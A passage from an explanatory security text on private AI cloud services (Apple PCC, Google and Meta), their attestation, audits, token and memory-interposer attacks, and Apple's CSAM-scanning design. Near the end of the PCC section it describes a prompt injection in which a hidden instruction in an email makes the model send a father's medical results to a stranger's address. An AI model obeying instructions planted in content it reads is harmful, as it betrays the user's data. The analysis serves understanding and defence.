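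4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen owner without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can test the promises and confirm that the servers run the software they examined.

A company can break a privacy policy's promise to delete data without outsiders knowing. Apple gives the example of an engineer who might log thousands of requests wholesale while troubleshooting a load balancer, the machine that distributes requests among servers. Apple therefore wants outsiders to be able to check the system as well as read the policy.

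### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner asks her phone to summarise a long email thread about her father's medical tests. In simplified form, the request goes like this:

1. The phone has already proved to Apple's Identity Service that it may use PCC, and has received a Token Granting Token (a "granting token" for short).
2. It has exchanged the granting token for a batch of one-time tokens from a separate service, which limits how many each device gets.
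3. A load balancer suggests several servers that are likely to be free.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and compares the software measurements with the public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can decrypt it.
5. The phone sends the encrypted request and a one-time token through a relay. A gateway checks the token but can't read the request.
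6. One of the servers decrypts the request, checks the granting token inside it, runs the model and returns the summary.
7. The server deletes the email thread and the summary.

An outside company operates the relay, which can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's servers can read the request but don't see the address. This keeps requests from being linked to addresses as long as the two companies don't combine what they know.

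The tokens let Apple limit each device's use of PCC without learning who sent a request. They rely on blind signatures, in which a service signs a number that it can't see. Suppose the service has a public key $(n, e)$ and a private key $d$, and the phone wants a signature on a token $m$. The phone picks a random number $r$ and sends

$$b = m \, r^e \bmod n.$$

The service signs $b$ by computing

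$$b^d \equiv m^d \, r^{ed} \equiv m^d \, r \pmod n.$$

The phone divides the result by $r$, which leaves the signature $m^d$.

With very small numbers, take $n = 33$, $e = 3$, $d = 7$, a token of 5 and a random number of 2. The service receives 7 and returns 28, and the phone halves this to get the signature 14. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, since $14^3 = 2{,}744$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, the service can't connect them to the 7 and 28 in its records, because other tokens with other random numbers would have produced the same 7. (Real keys are hundreds of digits long.)

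The owner relies most on step 4, in which her own phone refuses any server whose software isn't in the public log, even if the server has a valid certificate. Dittmar and colleagues identified the program on the phone that performs this check, but their experiments altered tokens, and they don't report offering the phone a server missing from the log.

The choice of servers makes it hard to target one person. Apple doesn't say how many servers there are, but suppose the load balancer picks 20 at random out of 10,000, and an attacker controls one of the 10,000. That server can decrypt 0.2% of requests. If the owner sends 250 requests, the chance that it can decrypt at least one of them is

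$$1 - 0.998^{250} \approx 39\%.$$

The owner therefore can't assume that all her requests will avoid the attacker's server, but the attacker can't choose whose requests reach it. To steer requests by internet address, the attacker would have to take over both the relay and the load balancer.

Deletion of users' data depends partly on hardware. At every restart, a server's Secure Enclave, a security chip, makes new random encryption keys for the disk and doesn't keep the old ones, so nobody can read data left from before the restart. Between restarts, the owner relies on the software to delete each request. Dittmar and colleagues note that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete what it has read. Apple also left out remote control tools and general-purpose logging, so only reports in fixed formats can leave a server. Researchers have to examine the software to confirm any of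 this.

### What outsiders can examine

Apple gives researchers much more than most companies do:

- They can download the binaries for every release, including the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's firmware in unencrypted form.
- They can read the source code of some security-critical parts under a limited-use licence. These parts include the program on the phone that checks servers against the log and the program that filters a server's logs.
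- They can run the server software on their own Macs in the Virtual Research Environment. It lets them send requests to demonstration models and alter the software to see what happens.
- They can earn rewards for reporting flaws. The 2024 list offers up to $1 million to someone who can run any code on a server remotely, and up to $250,000 for remote access to request data.

Researchers don't get the full source code, and Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds, so they can't confirm that the published source produces the binaries. The binaries also lack symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, so researchers have to work out what each piece of machine code does.

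Outsiders can learn more from Apple's log than from Google's log of Android apps, because Apple promises to publish the binary behind every PCC release. It gives itself up to 90 days after the log entry, or until the related software update comes out if that is sooner. Phones can use servers running the new release during that time. If a court ordered Apple to run a version that copied users' requests, outsiders might have only its hash for three months.

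The research environment has already helped to find a serious flaw. The finder was Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, according to the news report *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026). Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how he exploited a mistake in the program that sets up a server at startup. This let him write files with the highest privileges and redirect the server's activity reports, including data about AI requests, to his own machine. One check that could have stopped him was empty in Apple's published source code.

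Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000. His attack required supplying the configuration that the server loads at startup, so someone inside a data centre was probably more of a threat than an ordinary hacker. The phone's check would have done little to prevent the attack, because the flawed program was part of Apple's genuine software and its measurement would presumably have matched the log.

### What Dittmar and colleagues found

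Dittmar and colleagues, mainly at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt, studied the part of PCC that runs on the owner's device. They turned off a Mac's protection against changes to system programs, then watched how those programs communicated while the Notes app summarised a text. They found the same implementation on a research iPhone running iOS 26.2. Both devices used the protocol Apple described.

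They also wrote a chat program that could send PCC any question. At the time, Apple offered outside developers no interface for this, but it announced one in 2026, with a daily limit for each user. PCC may therefore soon receive data from many more apps.

Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues used their program to ask PCC thousands of questions from standard AI tests. They sent each question without context from earlier ones, and later repeated some of the questions and got the same results. They conclude that PCC's answers don't depend on earlier requests.

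The server's answers fit a server that keeps nothing, but they would be the same if it saved a copy of every request and never used the copies. The software itself is better evidence for deletion, because researchers can run and inspect it.

Apple's one-time tokens were less strictly single-use than its description suggested. Dittmar and colleagues restored a used token from a backup and found that PCC accepted it for two to five requests before rejecting it. This flaw mainly uses up Apple's computing time. It doesn't make an owner's requests easier to link to each other, because a phone doesn't normally reuse its tokens.

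A more worrying finding for privacy concerns a number called a salt. In the standard that Apple adapted, each token contains a random number. Apple instead calculates that number from the granting token $T$ and a salt $s$:

$$\text{nonce} = H(T \,\|\, s)$$

Anyone with the granting token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat this calculation and find out which requests came from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues say this could be serious, depending on who can get the salt. Apple gives all three values only to the server that handles the request. That server receives the granting token anyway, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably connect requests without the salt. The connected requests still wouldn't have a name attached, although a thread about her father's medical tests might well contain one.

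PCC also doesn't check that a one-time token came from the granting token sent with it, although Apple's documentation said it did. Dittmar and colleagues replaced one or both kinds of token on a Mac with tokens from another Mac, and PCC kept working.

One Mac's tokens can be used on another, which makes them worth stealing. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack in which malware copies the tokens from an owner's Mac after she clicks "Allow" on a prompt that she may not understand. The thief can then use PCC on her allowance, even from a Mac that Apple has blocked for overuse. If the thief uses up the allowance, the owner sees only a message that Apple Intelligence is unavailable.

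The thief doesn't get her messages, but the anonymity that protects her also makes the thief hard for Apple to trace. The missing check would catch only a thief who used one kind of token without the other, because a stolen pair still matches. Apple confirmed the attack, paid a reward and moved the tokens to better-protected storage in macOS 26.2. Zhou and colleagues call this fix incomplete and say Apple was working on further patches.

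Finally, Dittmar and colleagues blanked out parts of the granting token. PCC accepted the token without a valid signature, although the published source code includes a signature check. The immediate danger is small because an attacker still needs a valid one-time token. An attacker might later be able to evade the abuse controls that Apple plans to base on the granting token.

Zhou and colleagues found a setting in the source code that decides whether a failed check stops the request. It is off by default, so a server could run exactly the published program and still accept a bad signature. That would be much less serious than servers running software other than what Apple publishes. The setting probably explains most of what Dittmar and colleagues saw, but not all of it, since PCC did reject a completely blank granting token.

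Researchers therefore have to know a program's settings as well as its code. Apple's PCC security guide has a chapter on properties that Apple can use to manage a running server's behaviour, according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

Dittmar and colleagues reported all these problems to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks. That seems a reasonable response to the reusable tokens, but it is harder to justify for the salt, because clearer documentation doesn't make the requests harder to connect.

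### What Ernst & Young examined

Researchers can download PCC's software and study it on a Mac, but that doesn't let them check the servers' hardware. A phone trusts a server partly because Apple has issued a certificate for the keys in the server's Secure Enclave. If Apple issued a certificate to a server that somebody had tampered with, studying the software wouldn't reveal the tampering.

Apple says it takes detailed images of each server's components at the factory before sealing the server and switching on a tamper sensor. Staff check the server again when it arrives at the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server can get a certificate only after these steps.

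The accounting firm EY examined Apple's controls over this process, which Apple calls provisioning, for the year from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Each server must pass five checks. People from three separate Apple teams must take part whenever certificates are issued, so one dishonest employee should not be able to approve a rigged machine. Apple's tools also compare the server's software with the public log and confirm that the signing hardware has issued no certificates outside the official procedure.

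EY concluded that the controls were effective and gave "reasonable assurance", the standard term for strong evidence short of a guarantee. It published this in a SOC 3 report, a public summary that accounting firms write about a company's internal controls. Apple issues a new report every quarter, covering the previous 12 months.

EY did not test physical security at the sites of three outside companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, that house some of the servers. This is a significant omission because someone who can physically reach a server has more ways to attack it. Apple reads those companies' own audit reports once a year.

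The report also doesn't assess whether the assistant works well. Apple states that the examinations did not evaluate "the performance or integrity" of its AI services and that the auditor gives no assurance about them. The report opens with a notice that outsiders such as the owner may read it but "may not rely on" it. That notice protects EY from legal claims and doesn't mean that the examination was poor, but the owner has no recourse against EY if the report's conclusion is wrong.

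### Servers in Google's data centres

EY's examination covered a year that ended shortly before Apple extended PCC beyond its own servers. In June 2026, Apple announced new AI models built with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Google Cloud runs the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and "agentic tool-use", in which a model uses other software to carry out a task. An assistant that acts for its owner is therefore especially likely to need Google's servers.

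PCC originally relied on Apple's chips and software. On Google Cloud, its trusted computing base also includes Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. The Intel and Nvidia hardware isolates the program that handles a request from the rest of the machine, and Titan helps check that the machine starts correctly. Nvidia says its Blackwell processors handle the computing for some of the new features.

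In addition to this isolation, Apple promises to open the software that runs the machine underneath PCC to the same inspection as the rest. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple have developed an open-source version of that software for this purpose. If the rest of the system is as open, outsiders will be able to read more of its code than they can on Apple's own servers.

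Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. It can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. The ledger is meant to catch an attack that the software log can't reveal. An attacker could buy a genuine processor, run Apple's published software on it in a private laboratory and tamper with the hardware. The attestation might look correct, but the machine wouldn't be in the ledger. The ledger stops this attack only if something checks it before the machine receives requests, and Apple's announcement doesn't describe that check.

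Apple requires sensitive components to have at least two independent roots of trust, which guards against a single stolen key. The rule helps less against someone with physical access to the server, who may be able to attack both.

Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer. It didn't say which protections were missing at first, so an owner who tried the preview couldn't tell from the announcement which ones were protecting her data.

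Apple promised to publish all the binaries for these servers, provide research tools and give researchers access to live servers in a special mode. It also promised an updated security guide later in 2026. The revised contents list that ConductAtlas recorded is undated. Google Cloud does not appear in any of its topics, although a general hardware chapter may cover it.

The revised list shows that PCC is changing from a service that answers single requests into one that runs assistants. A new chapter describes a "Multi-Turn Agent" that works over a lasting connection with "bounded cross-request state", meaning that it keeps some information from one request to the next. An assistant needs this for tasks with several steps, but it makes Apple's promise to keep nothing after a response harder to interpret, because the owner now has to know when a task ends and what the server keeps until then.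 Dittmar and colleagues tested only separate questions, so their results don't cover information kept between requests.

### A private answer can still be wrong

PCC protects the owner's data from the company that operates the server, but the model's answers can be wrong even when the data is safe. When Dittmar and colleagues gave PCC's model a personality test, it tended to agree with whatever statement it was given. It could agree both that it preferred working in teams and that it preferred working alone. On harder exam questions, it sometimes reasoned in circles, typically for about 22 seconds, and never gave an answer.

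The phone's check can't detect a bad model either. Apple protects the model's files against tampering in the same way as the rest of the server's software, which makes it harder for someone to give one owner a special model. But if the original model is bad, every server can run it and still pass the check.

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send her father's test results to his new doctor, whose address is in an email thread. A stranger has added an email to the thread with a hidden instruction to use a different address. The phone verifies the server, and the relay hides where the request came from. The server decrypts the thread, and the model follows the stranger's instruction. The phone receives the false address over a secure connection and sends the results there. The server then deletes the request, as Apple promised, so Apple has no copy that could help the owner find out what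 went wrong.

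## Google's and Meta's private AI servers

Google and Meta have built services that, like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, are meant to let a large AI model process the owner's data without the company being able to read it. Both companies hired security firms to examine their services, and the reports are public. Both services depend on AMD server processors. In 2025, researchers defeated these processors' memory protection with cheap equipment.

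Meta's Private Processing works inside WhatsApp, where it can summarise unread messages or suggest wording. WhatsApp already encrypts messages so that Meta can't read them. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that when Private Processing is used, nobody outside a conversation can read the messages, "not even Meta or WhatsApp". Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. In *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) makes nearly the same promise for Google, that no one but the owner can access the data, "not even Google".

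### How the two services differ

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how WhatsApp summarizes unread messages. The app sends nothing to the AI servers until the owner taps the summary button. It then collects the text of the messages and the senders' display names. On Android, it also collects the captions of pictures and videos, but not the files themselves. The company Fastly relays the encrypted batch to Meta without the owner's internet address. One of Meta's servers, the orchestrator, decrypts the batch and passes it to a second server, where a model writes the summary. A model on a third server checks that the summary meets Meta's standards.

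All three servers run as confidential virtual machines. The processor encrypts each machine's memory with a key that only it holds, so whoever controls the rest of the computer sees only scrambled data. AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. Google also uses SEV-SNP for the servers that receive and route requests, but its Gemini models run on TPUs, AI chips that Google designs itself. Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the protection on these chips as comparable to that of an enclave.

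| | Meta's Private Processing | Google's Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | AMD processors, Nvidia graphics processors | AMD processors, Google's own TPUs |
| Relay | Fastly | Cloudflare and Fastly |
| Public log | Cloudflare keeps it and signs the entries | Google publishes its own ledger of hashes |
| What the phone checks | AMD's attestation and Cloudflare's signature | That the server can use a key reserved for approved servers |

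Meta's system differs most in how the phone checks the server. WhatsApp includes AMD's root key and Cloudflare's public key. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that the app asks the orchestrator for an attestation and for Cloudflare's signed proof that the measurement is in the log. If either is wrong, the app closes the connection. The orchestrator checks the two model servers in the same way.

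A Pixel phone does less of this work itself. It encrypts the data so that only the holder of a private key can read it, and Google keeps that key in an internal service called Keystore. Keystore uses the key for a server only if the server has a permit from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the permit after checking the server's attestation. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement and calls Borg Prime the central gatekeeper.

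The owner of a Pixel has to trust that Google compared the measurements. Google's ledger lists the hashes of its server programs, but this helps her only if someone outside Google can confirm that the servers run those programs. In November 2025, Google promised that future releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### Three paid audits

The security company NCC Group reviewed both services, and Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's.

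| | Google, by NCC Group | WhatsApp, by NCC Group | WhatsApp, by Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April to September 2025 | First half of 2025 | February 2025; fixes checked in April and May |
| Effort | 100 person-days | 115 person-days | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 days on fixes |
| Access | Documents, selected source code, demonstrations | Source code, some tests in development systems | Full source code and running servers |
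| Findings | 11 (3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational) | 21 | 28 (8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational) |
| Outcome | All marked "Reported" | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted | 16 resolved, 4 partly, 8 unresolved |
| Left out | AMD's platform, the phone apps | The outside companies' own services | Physical attacks, prompt injection, AMD's and Nvidia's firmware |

Google has the fewest findings, but its service isn't necessarily the safest. Hess and colleagues, the Trail of Bits team, could start Meta's servers on deliberately altered host software and observe the result. NCC Group's team had to rely more on what Google told and showed them. For example, they lacked permission to check for themselves that a crashing program doesn't save a copy of its memory, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. They couldn't confirm that only those three programs handle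 readable user data, and they gave only a "light-touch" review to more than 370 internal services that Google's servers could contact.

Two of the three medium findings at Google are ways to overload the system, and the third is a way to identify its users. An owner's phone contacts one Google server to get a token and another to send her request. If she is the only person using the service at that moment, Google can tell from the timing that the request is hers. Google replied that so many people use the service at once that this attack is only theoretical. The report's summary describes the risk of overload attacks as low, which is slightly milder than the medium rating in the findings.

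The Google report's most important conclusion, which isn't among its numbered findings, is that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, but Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose their data. It could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a permit to a modified server that copies every request. Anderson and colleagues regard this power as unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can always add a way to extract the data. The phrase "not even Google" is therefore fair when applied to a rogue administrator, but not to the company as a whole.

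This power does seem unavoidable, but Google needn't be able to use it unseen. In Apple's and Meta's systems, the phone checks the server's program against a public log, so a modified program's hash would at least be on record. Google's design had no such check at launch. Anderson and colleagues note that only Google, and auditors it gives access to, can verify whether somebody has compromised the system.

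Meta fixed most of the serious problems in WhatsApp's service before launch. For instance, both audit teams found that the app fetched one of its encryption keys from Meta. Meta could have given one owner a unique key and used it to recognise her requests, even though they passed through the relay. The app now appears to rely on a source outside Meta's control for that key, since Bakos Lang and colleagues list Fastly's verification key among those the app carries for this purpose.

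Meta chose not to fix some lesser problems. One is on the phone, where the servers' protections don't apply. When a server returns certain errors, the app can copy the server's reply into a diagnostic log that Meta's engineers can read, and Meta keeps these logs for 30 or 90 days. Hess and colleagues rated this low, and Meta answered that it relies on code review to keep sensitive data out of its logs. An owner might have rated it higher, since the reply could contain something from her messages.

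Ratings also vary between auditors. NCC Group listed among its most notable findings that an attacker could have kept using old server software with known flaws indefinitely. Trail of Bits rated what appears to be the same problem, that log entries never expired, as only informational. Meta fixed the problem, but the difference in ratings shows that counts of "high" findings are hard to compare unless the same auditors assigned them.

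A firm's later summary of its own work can also be less precise than the report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) opens by saying that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. Yet two of the eight high-severity findings were only partly resolved. One is that outsiders can't rebuild the server software from public source code. The other concerns which processors the app accepts, and it matters a great deal for the attacks on server memory.

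### How an altered server passed the check

One of the high-severity findings in WhatsApp's service shows how a server can pass the phone's check and still behave differently from the software in the log. Meta has fixed it. Before the fix, an attack would have gone like this:

1. The server starts, and the AMD processor measures its software $s$. The result is $m = H(s)$, which is in Cloudflare's log.
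2. The server then loads a file of settings $c$ from the computer that hosts it. These are environment variables, short named values that programs read when they start.
3. A malicious employee at Meta has added a variable that makes Linux load an extra piece of code into each program.
4. The owner's phone asks for an attestation and receives $m$ with a valid signature. It finds $m$ in the log and sends her messages.
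5. The extra code runs inside the protected machine, where it can read the messages and send copies to another server.

Every check in step 4 gives the correct result. The processor is genuine, and the server did start with the published software. But the measurement $H(s)$ covers only $s$, and the server's behaviour also depends on $c$, so the employee can change that behaviour by replacing $c$ with $c'$ without changing the measurement. Encrypting the memory doesn't help, because the extra code is inside the encrypted area.

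There are two ways to close such a gap. The vendor can include the settings in the measurement, so that

$$m = H(s \,\|\, c)$$

and any change to $c$ produces a value that isn't in the log. Or it can treat the settings as hostile and restrict what they can do. Meta chose the second way here. The server now accepts only letters, digits and a few symbols in these variables, and it rejects the ones known to be dangerous.

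The first way is more robust, because nobody has to foresee which settings an attacker could misuse, but every routine change to a setting then needs a new log entry. Meta did use it to fix a related flaw, in which the host could give the server a false list of its hardware. The server would have given the fake devices access to its memory. Now a false list changes the measurement, and the phone refuses to connect.

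Selmanaj's attack on Apple's Private Cloud Compute also used configuration that the server loads at startup. At Google, NCC Group couldn't tell whether some programs depend on configuration files that the log doesn't cover, and recommended logging those files too. Since all three companies have had trouble with configuration, an outsider should probably ask about it first.

Another flaw was that WhatsApp's servers did not include a fresh random number from the phone in their attestations. Someone who extracted one server's encryption key and saved its attestation could have presented both to any phone, from any computer, indefinitely. Trail of Bits reports that Meta now ties each attestation to one connection.

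### Attacks on server memory

Even a complete and fresh measurement depends on the processor that signs it. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the kind of processors these services use. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
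| Battering RAM | DDR4 | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX | About $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel SGX and TDX | Under $1,000 |

Intel's counterparts to AMD's technology are SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The KU Leuven and Birmingham researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their interposer behaves normally while the server starts, "passing all trust checks", and turns malicious later. A measurement taken at startup can't reveal this change.

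In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended such attacks to DDR5 memory, so buying newer servers doesn't solve the problem. They used second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, which made it easy to dismiss the threat as one for well-funded laboratories. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a data centre's operator already has, though a thief would find it hard to get both.

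The weakness they exploited comes from a compromise in the design. Older versions of SGX, for personal computers, could detect tampering with the encrypted memory but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, the makers of server processors dropped some of these safeguards and adopted deterministic encryption. If a program writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. An observer can't read the values but can see which ones recur. Chuang and colleagues used these repetitions to work out an attestation key on an Intel server that Intel's status check rated as fully up to date.

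Someone who steals an attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass as a protected server by signing the measurement of the genuine software. A phone then finds that measurement in the public log and sends its data to the attacker.

Chuang and colleagues could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This matters for designs that rely on two roots of trust, as Apple's newest servers do, because a second root adds little unless something proves that both are in the same machine.

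The results against AMD are more limited, which matters for Google and Meta. On AMD's latest server processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they don't report extracting the processor's own attestation key. They showed that an attacker can steal secrets from such a machine, but not that the attacker can then impersonate any machine. They didn't attack Google's or Meta's servers.

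Hess and colleagues found that attestation keys from older AMD processors, which other researchers had broken, were freely available online. WhatsApp would have accepted a signature from one of these keys because it didn't check whether the processor belonged to Meta. A Meta employee who could redirect traffic within the company's network could have used such a key without touching a protected server.

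Hess and colleagues recommended that the app reject any processor that isn't on an approved list. Meta instead began publishing the identities of its approved machines in an outside log, and considered this enough. A log lets outsiders notice an unknown machine, but probably only after it has received someone's messages. Trail of Bits counts the finding as partly resolved. Meta plans to have its machines prove their identity cryptographically in a future design.

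### When the operator owns the building

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD confirms the TEE.fail result and says it plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position. It also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update.

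This position is reasonable for many customers. A hospital that rents servers from a cloud company mainly wants protection from hackers and the company's other customers. It can accept that someone inside the building could defeat the encryption by tampering with the hardware, because it trusts the cloud company to control who gets in. AMD has not broken a promise, because it said from the start what its technology would not do.

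Meta uses these processors to support a larger promise than their makers give. It says that even Meta can't read the owner's messages, but Meta runs the data centres, employs the technicians and decides which machines go into service. The processor makers assume that the data centre's operator keeps attackers out, and here the operator is the party the owner wants protection from. Their reply is therefore not enough in this case, although the gap is more in Meta's promise than in AMD's processor.

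None of the three audits closed this gap. NCC Group's review for Google excluded AMD's platform. Hess and colleagues assumed that Meta's engineers might have lasting physical access to the servers, but excluded specialised physical attacks on production machines. In August 2025, Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks on WhatsApp's service infeasible as long as the logs include the identities of Meta's machines. They were considering attacks that disturb the processor itself, which require custom tools, advanced skills and time to experiment. AMD published its notice about TEE.fail two months later.

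That judgement is still fairly sound when the attacker is an outsider with a stolen key, provided that somebody watches the list of machines. It is less sound when the attacker is Meta, because if Meta put an interposer in one of its own approved servers, the server's identity would still be on the list.

The remedies Chuang and colleagues describe have the same limit. Some of the blockchain services they studied have started to require proof that a processor is in a known data centre, or to accept only particular processors. This keeps out attackers who run a server at home, but it doesn't protect against the data centre's owner. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks on the connection between processor and memory to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because a real fix requires a new kind of memory encryption.

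In the meantime, the best protection against the operator is to have somebody else watch the hardware. Hess and colleagues recommend seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, records of who has handled each processor, and eventually checks by third parties. Apple already lets an outside observer monitor how it installs its servers. The relay also limits what an operator can do with one compromised machine, since Meta can't easily send a chosen owner's requests to it. But an operator could still get everyone's messages by compromising more machines.

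Attacks on memory make a limited difference to the security of Google's servers. A technician acting alone would still have to get past guards and cameras to plant an interposer. Google itself would not need to plant one, because it could instruct Borg Prime to approve a modified server.

### How long an audit stays true

Each of these audits covers a stated part of the system at a stated time, and within those limits its finding can be very good evidence. Hess and colleagues had the source code and a month to look, and they saw no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or kept any afterwards. Payment does not seem to have softened the results much, since NCC Group's client had to publish a statement that it could expose its users' data. The client influences the results more through the scope, because auditors cannot find flaws in components that the contract leaves out.

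The software has kept changing since it was reviewed. NCC Group examined WhatsApp's code as it stood when the review began and warned that the launch version might differ. The list of services that Google's servers could contact dates from 20 June 2025. The WhatsApp audits also concentrated on message summaries, but heise online's *WhatsApp's AI writing help promises maximum data protection* cites both audits when describing a different feature, one that suggests wording. The two features share much of their machinery, so the audits are relevant to the writing aid, but they don't cover the parts specific to it.

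An auditor could make the date matter less by publishing the measurement of the exact version it examined. WhatsApp already receives the server's measurement in every attestation, so the app could show the owner whether the servers still run the audited software. After the next update, it would show that they don't, until somebody had examined the changes. As a step in this direction, Hess and colleagues suggest that an outside reviewer examine the changes and report publicly on them when Meta can't publish a new version promptly, for example because it fixes a flaw that is still secret. Meta would still choose and pay the reviewer.

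## Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos on the phone

Apple, Google and Meta designed their private AI servers to keep themselves from seeing the owner's data. By contrast, a function that Apple proposed in August 2021 would sometimes have reported an iPhone's owner. The phone would have compared her photos with a list of known images of child sexual abuse as it uploaded them to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo store. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) dates the announcement to 5 August and distinguishes this plan from two others announced with it. One of those, a warning to children about explicit pictures in Messages, never reported anything to Apple.

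The danger to the owner here comes from the vendor, however good its purpose. Yet Apple (2021) claimed in a review of the design's security that an owner need not trust Apple or any other single organisation to be confident that the system worked as advertised.

### How the phone would compare photos

An ordinary hash is no use for recognising pictures, because resizing a photo changes its hash completely. Apple used a perceptual hash called NeuralHash, which gives the same result for a picture and a slightly altered copy. A neural network first describes the picture as a list of numbers. As The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains, NeuralHash then reduces each measurement to a single bit. The bit records which side of a dividing line the picture falls on, and a cropped or resized copy usually falls on the same side. ("CSAM" stands for child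 sexual abuse material.)

The whole process would have gone like this:

1. Child-safety organisations compute the NeuralHashes of known abuse images and give Apple the hashes without the images.
2. Apple keeps only the hashes that at least two organisations under different governments have submitted. It encrypts them and includes them in the operating system.
3. The phone compares each photo with this database during the upload. It puts the result, which it can't read, into a "safety voucher" along with a low-resolution copy of the photo.
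4. If an account has more than 30 matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for the matching photos.
5. A second perceptual hash checks the low-resolution copies, and then an Apple employee looks at them.
6. If the employee confirms that they show child abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child-safety organisation, which works with the police. In the United States this is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

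The third step uses private set intersection, a method for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Apple keeps a secret number $a$. It converts each listed hash $x$ into a value $F(x)$ and puts only $P = F(x)^a$ on the phone, along with two public values, $g$ and $L = g^a$. For a photo with the hash $y$, the phone looks up the entry $P$ at the position that $y$ indicates. It picks random numbers $b$ and $c$ and computes

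$$Q = F(y)^b g^c, \qquad S = P^b L^c.$$

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from $S$, but sends Apple only $Q$. If the photo is on the list, $P = F(y)^a$, and Apple can recover the key because

$$Q^a = F(y)^{ab} g^{ac} = P^b L^c = S.$$

If the photo isn't on the list, $Q^a$ gives the wrong key. The phone does the same calculation either way and can't tell which result Apple will get. (All of this uses arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from $g^a$ to $a$.)

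The version in Apple's plan adds a threshold, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021). Opening the outer lock of a matching voucher gives Apple only one share of another key, and Apple needs the whole key to see the low-resolution copies. If the key is 7 and two shares are enough to recover it, the phone picks a line that equals 7 at $x = 0$, such as $7 + 3x$, and puts a different point from the line in each voucher. Apple can't find the key from (1, 10) alone, because a line through that point could have any value at $x = 0$, but adding (2, 13) determines the line and therefore the key. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 31 points to reconstruct.

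Apple could still have counted the outer locks it opened and learned that somebody had, for example, twelve matches. To prevent this, the phone would have replaced some real vouchers with fakes that looked like matches. Below the threshold, Apple couldn't have told the fakes from real matches.

### One in a trillion

Apple said that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. It first used NeuralHash to compare 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's list, which produced three false matches. A second test, on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography, produced none.

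For its calculation, Apple assumed a much worse error rate of one in a million. It called this a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times three in 100 million. It also assumed that every photo library was larger than the largest one it actually stored, but didn't give the size. If a library has $N$ photos and each has an independent chance $p$ of a false match, the chance of more than 30 false matches is

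$$\sum_{k=31}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}.$$

If the chance $p$ of a false match is one in a million per photo, the threshold of 30 keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, even for a library of six million photos.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that false matches are independent. Suppose an owner takes 40 nearly identical photos of a birthday cake. If one of them falsely matches an entry, most of the others probably will too, because NeuralHash is built to ignore small differences. One coincidence could then push her over the threshold. The employee would report nothing after seeing the cake, but would have looked at her private photos. The calculation also leaves out false matches that somebody might create on purpose.

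### What an owner could have checked

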